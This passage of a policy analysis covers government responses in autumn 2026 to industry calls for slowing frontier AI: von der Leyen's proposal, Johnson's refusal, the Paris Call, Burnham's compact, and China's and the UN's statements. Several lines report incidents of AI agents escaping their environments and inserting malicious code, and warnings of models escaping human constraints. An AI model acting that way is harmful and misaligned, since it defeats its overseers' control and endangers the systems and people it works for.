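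None of this would add to the EU's powers. The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models already applied, and the AI Office could enforce them. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the plan still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the strongest systems. Uuk also asked what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control.

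Von der Leyen justified the proposal by saying that the industry's chief executives had called for a slowdown on "self-recursive" models, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. Her speech also cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, complained to Soares and Jahangir that Amodei's rhetoric had been "copied almost wholesale".

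In a separate passage near the start of her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) did mention people's worries about the cost of living, housing, and the effect of fast-changing technology on jobs and society. The last of these is at most a general worry about AI.

The speed of the response looks less significant because the address was scheduled before Amodei's essay appeared. The Commission president gives this address every September, and EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, had already announced the date of 16 September. The essay appeared less than four days before that date. If it had come out in October, the Commission might have replied later and in a less prominent place.

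The EU also had little to lose by supporting a slowdown, since the companies that would have to slow down are mostly American. In her 2025 address, von der Leyen called European AI essential to the continent's independence, but a year later she said Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. The offer of cooperation with Canada was part of a much larger bargain. Prime Minister Mark Carney was a guest at the 2026 speech, which also proposed making Canada the EU's first associate member.

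### Why Washington answered differently

Johnson responded on 13 September, the day after the executives' statements, that Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and that the companies "can self-regulate". Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he also rejected a transnational agency for AI. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Kongresleder afviser at bremse udvikling af AI* (2026) reports that Trump agreed with Johnson about the risk of losing to China.

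Johnson's and von der Leyen's responses were more similar in practice than they sounded. Johnson said that he and Trump were calling the heads of the big AI companies to the White House within a week, and von der Leyen proposed much the same in Europe. He also wanted independent auditors and more openness from developers, and Amodei had asked for outside evaluators too. The comparison is uneven, though, because Johnson was rejecting a law that would stop development, while von der Leyen, whom nobody had asked to impose a moratorium, was offering to discuss slowing it.

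Still, one leader endorsed a slower pace and the other did not, and American politicians most often cited rivalry with China as the reason. Amodei had partly conceded the point in the essay, where he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. If the lead were six months, American developers could take six months longer over their next models and still be level with China. On this reasoning, a longer slowdown would need an agreement with China.

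That helps explain why a government that rejected a pause then opened talks with its rival. After a summit later in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, added that humans must always take part in AI-assisted military decisions. Voice of America (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

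In Change Research's April poll, most registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if it meant ceding the lead, so American voters did not force the China argument on their leaders. But Republican politicians answer mainly to Republican voters, who are less alarmed. In a YouGov poll conducted between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Johnson's position went against the average American's view but was much closer to the average Republican's.

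Some people on the right did want action. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee and a prominent critic of data centres, called for guardrails to protect children, workers and national security. She also wanted to make sure "China doesn't win the AI race", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), a Fox News report. A Republican could agree with her on both points and still vote against a pause.

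Industry influence is a weaker explanation here than it was for the AI Act. In 2023 companies lobbied against binding rules and three governments backed them. In 2026 the leaders of the most advanced developers asked for restraint, but the Speaker declined to legislate it. The industry was divided, though. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued on 15 September that competition already gave companies a reason to build safely. David Sacks, a former Trump official with a large following in Silicon Valley, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their calls were either a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain, or an election-season trick.

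Sacks and the companies each had a point about waiting for the government. A developer that slows down alone falls behind the others, and an agreement among all of them may be illegal without the exemption Amodei wanted. Johnson's advice that "If they want to slow it down, they should" did not solve that problem.

By early December, members of Congress had responded to the alarm with three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, each of which would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by then.

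### Paris, London, Beijing and the UN

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched by President Macron, was the closest governments came to a common position that autumn. France and Canada were among the six countries that signed on 9 November, alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China and Meta did not sign. Neither did Google, although Hassabis had praised Amodei's essay two months before.

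Burnham's plan is broader and slower. On 30 November he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, much the same danger von der Leyen had named. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office published the plan as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

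Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this order, because a British law would bind only companies that operate in Britain, while an international agreement could reach the rest. But in February 2025 the government had restated its ambition to legislate, and 21 months later there was still no bill, despite Britons' strong preference for safety-first rules.

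China's official language became more alarmed during the same weeks. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI's abilities, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). On 3 November, China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

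António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further on timing than any of these governments. On 23 November he asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres doesn't face voters, so fear of losing votes can't explain his call.

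### The four conditions

General support for regulation easily meets the timing condition, because pollsters had recorded it in Europe years earlier. Support for slowing down meets it less clearly. YouGov finished its German interviews on a pause two days before von der Leyen spoke, and the American results reached the press two days after. The Commission could have sensed the public mood without a poll, since Coxon's post had spread very widely, but it could not have known how many Europeans wanted a slowdown. Governments that acted in November could consult the September polls, so their decisions meet the condition.

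Government responses matched public opinion poorly. The French and American publics were within a point of each other on fear of extinction, yet France launched the Paris Call and the United States stayed out. Canada was one of the six signatories, so at most five of the EU's 27 governments signed. The publics of the other 22 or more range from very worried to fairly calm. Chinese participants in the December 2025 experiment had no clear preference for safety over innovation, yet the party's journal was publishing on human survival.

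There is little evidence that voters influenced Brussels, where von der Leyen cited chief executives, and more that they influenced Washington. Writing 51 days before the midterm elections, Berkowitz described legislators realising they could win points by cracking down on AI and begging Johnson to keep the House in session, which he refused to do. This is a journalist's reading of the legislators' motives, but the record of the AI Act contains less evidence of voters' influence than that.

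Explanations other than public opinion fit these events well. The executives' calls and the agents' misbehaviour explain the content of von der Leyen's proposal, down to its wording. Europe's small stake in frontier development made the proposal easy for her to make. Competition with China explains Johnson's refusal and the dialogue that followed. Macron had hosted the 2025 summit and had an obvious interest in leading the next initiative.

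Opinion and policy may also have moved together in the autumn because the same warnings reached voters and ministers in the same week and each group reacted independently, whether or not ministers looked at polls. The agreement on "human control" is a good example. Americans gave it a high priority in AP-NORC's October poll, and within weeks the Chinese government and Burnham were both using the phrase. It may have suited so many of them because it commits nobody to a particular pace of development.

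### Did earlier worry make the move safe?

The better argument for public influence is that opinion gave leaders room to act, even if it did not push them to. In autumn 2025, majorities in seven EU countries already put effective regulation ahead of encouraging AI. Few people in any Western poll wanted AI to go faster. In Germany, majorities of party supporters from the Greens to the AfD backed a conditional pause, so no large party had much to gain by attacking a slowdown. In the United States, the parties' supporters were far apart on whether AI was moving too fast. On this view, opinion partly explains the difference between EU and US policy, because worry crossed party lines in Europe but increasingly did not in the United States.

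This is plausible, and it fits what is known about how governments respond to public opinion better than the idea that von der Leyen was seeking votes. She would not face a European election until 2029, while the whole US House was seven weeks from an election. If fear of losing votes had been the main motive, the American response should have been stronger than the European one.

But earlier worry can't explain why the position changed when it did. Europeans had wanted AI regulated for years, while the Commission proposed lighter rules as well as stricter ones. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, speaking to Soares and Jahangir, accused von der Leyen of praising guardrails after teaming up with the industry to deregulate. The omnibus that delayed the high-risk rules had taken effect in July. Between then and mid-September, the main changes were in what the companies were saying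 and the incidents that alarmed them.

It is also uncertain how safe the move was, because the Commission did not ask Europeans to give up anything. Meeting American executives does not delay chatbots or make them more expensive. Support for a slowdown might be quite different after a year in which new models were delayed while Chinese ones arrived on time.
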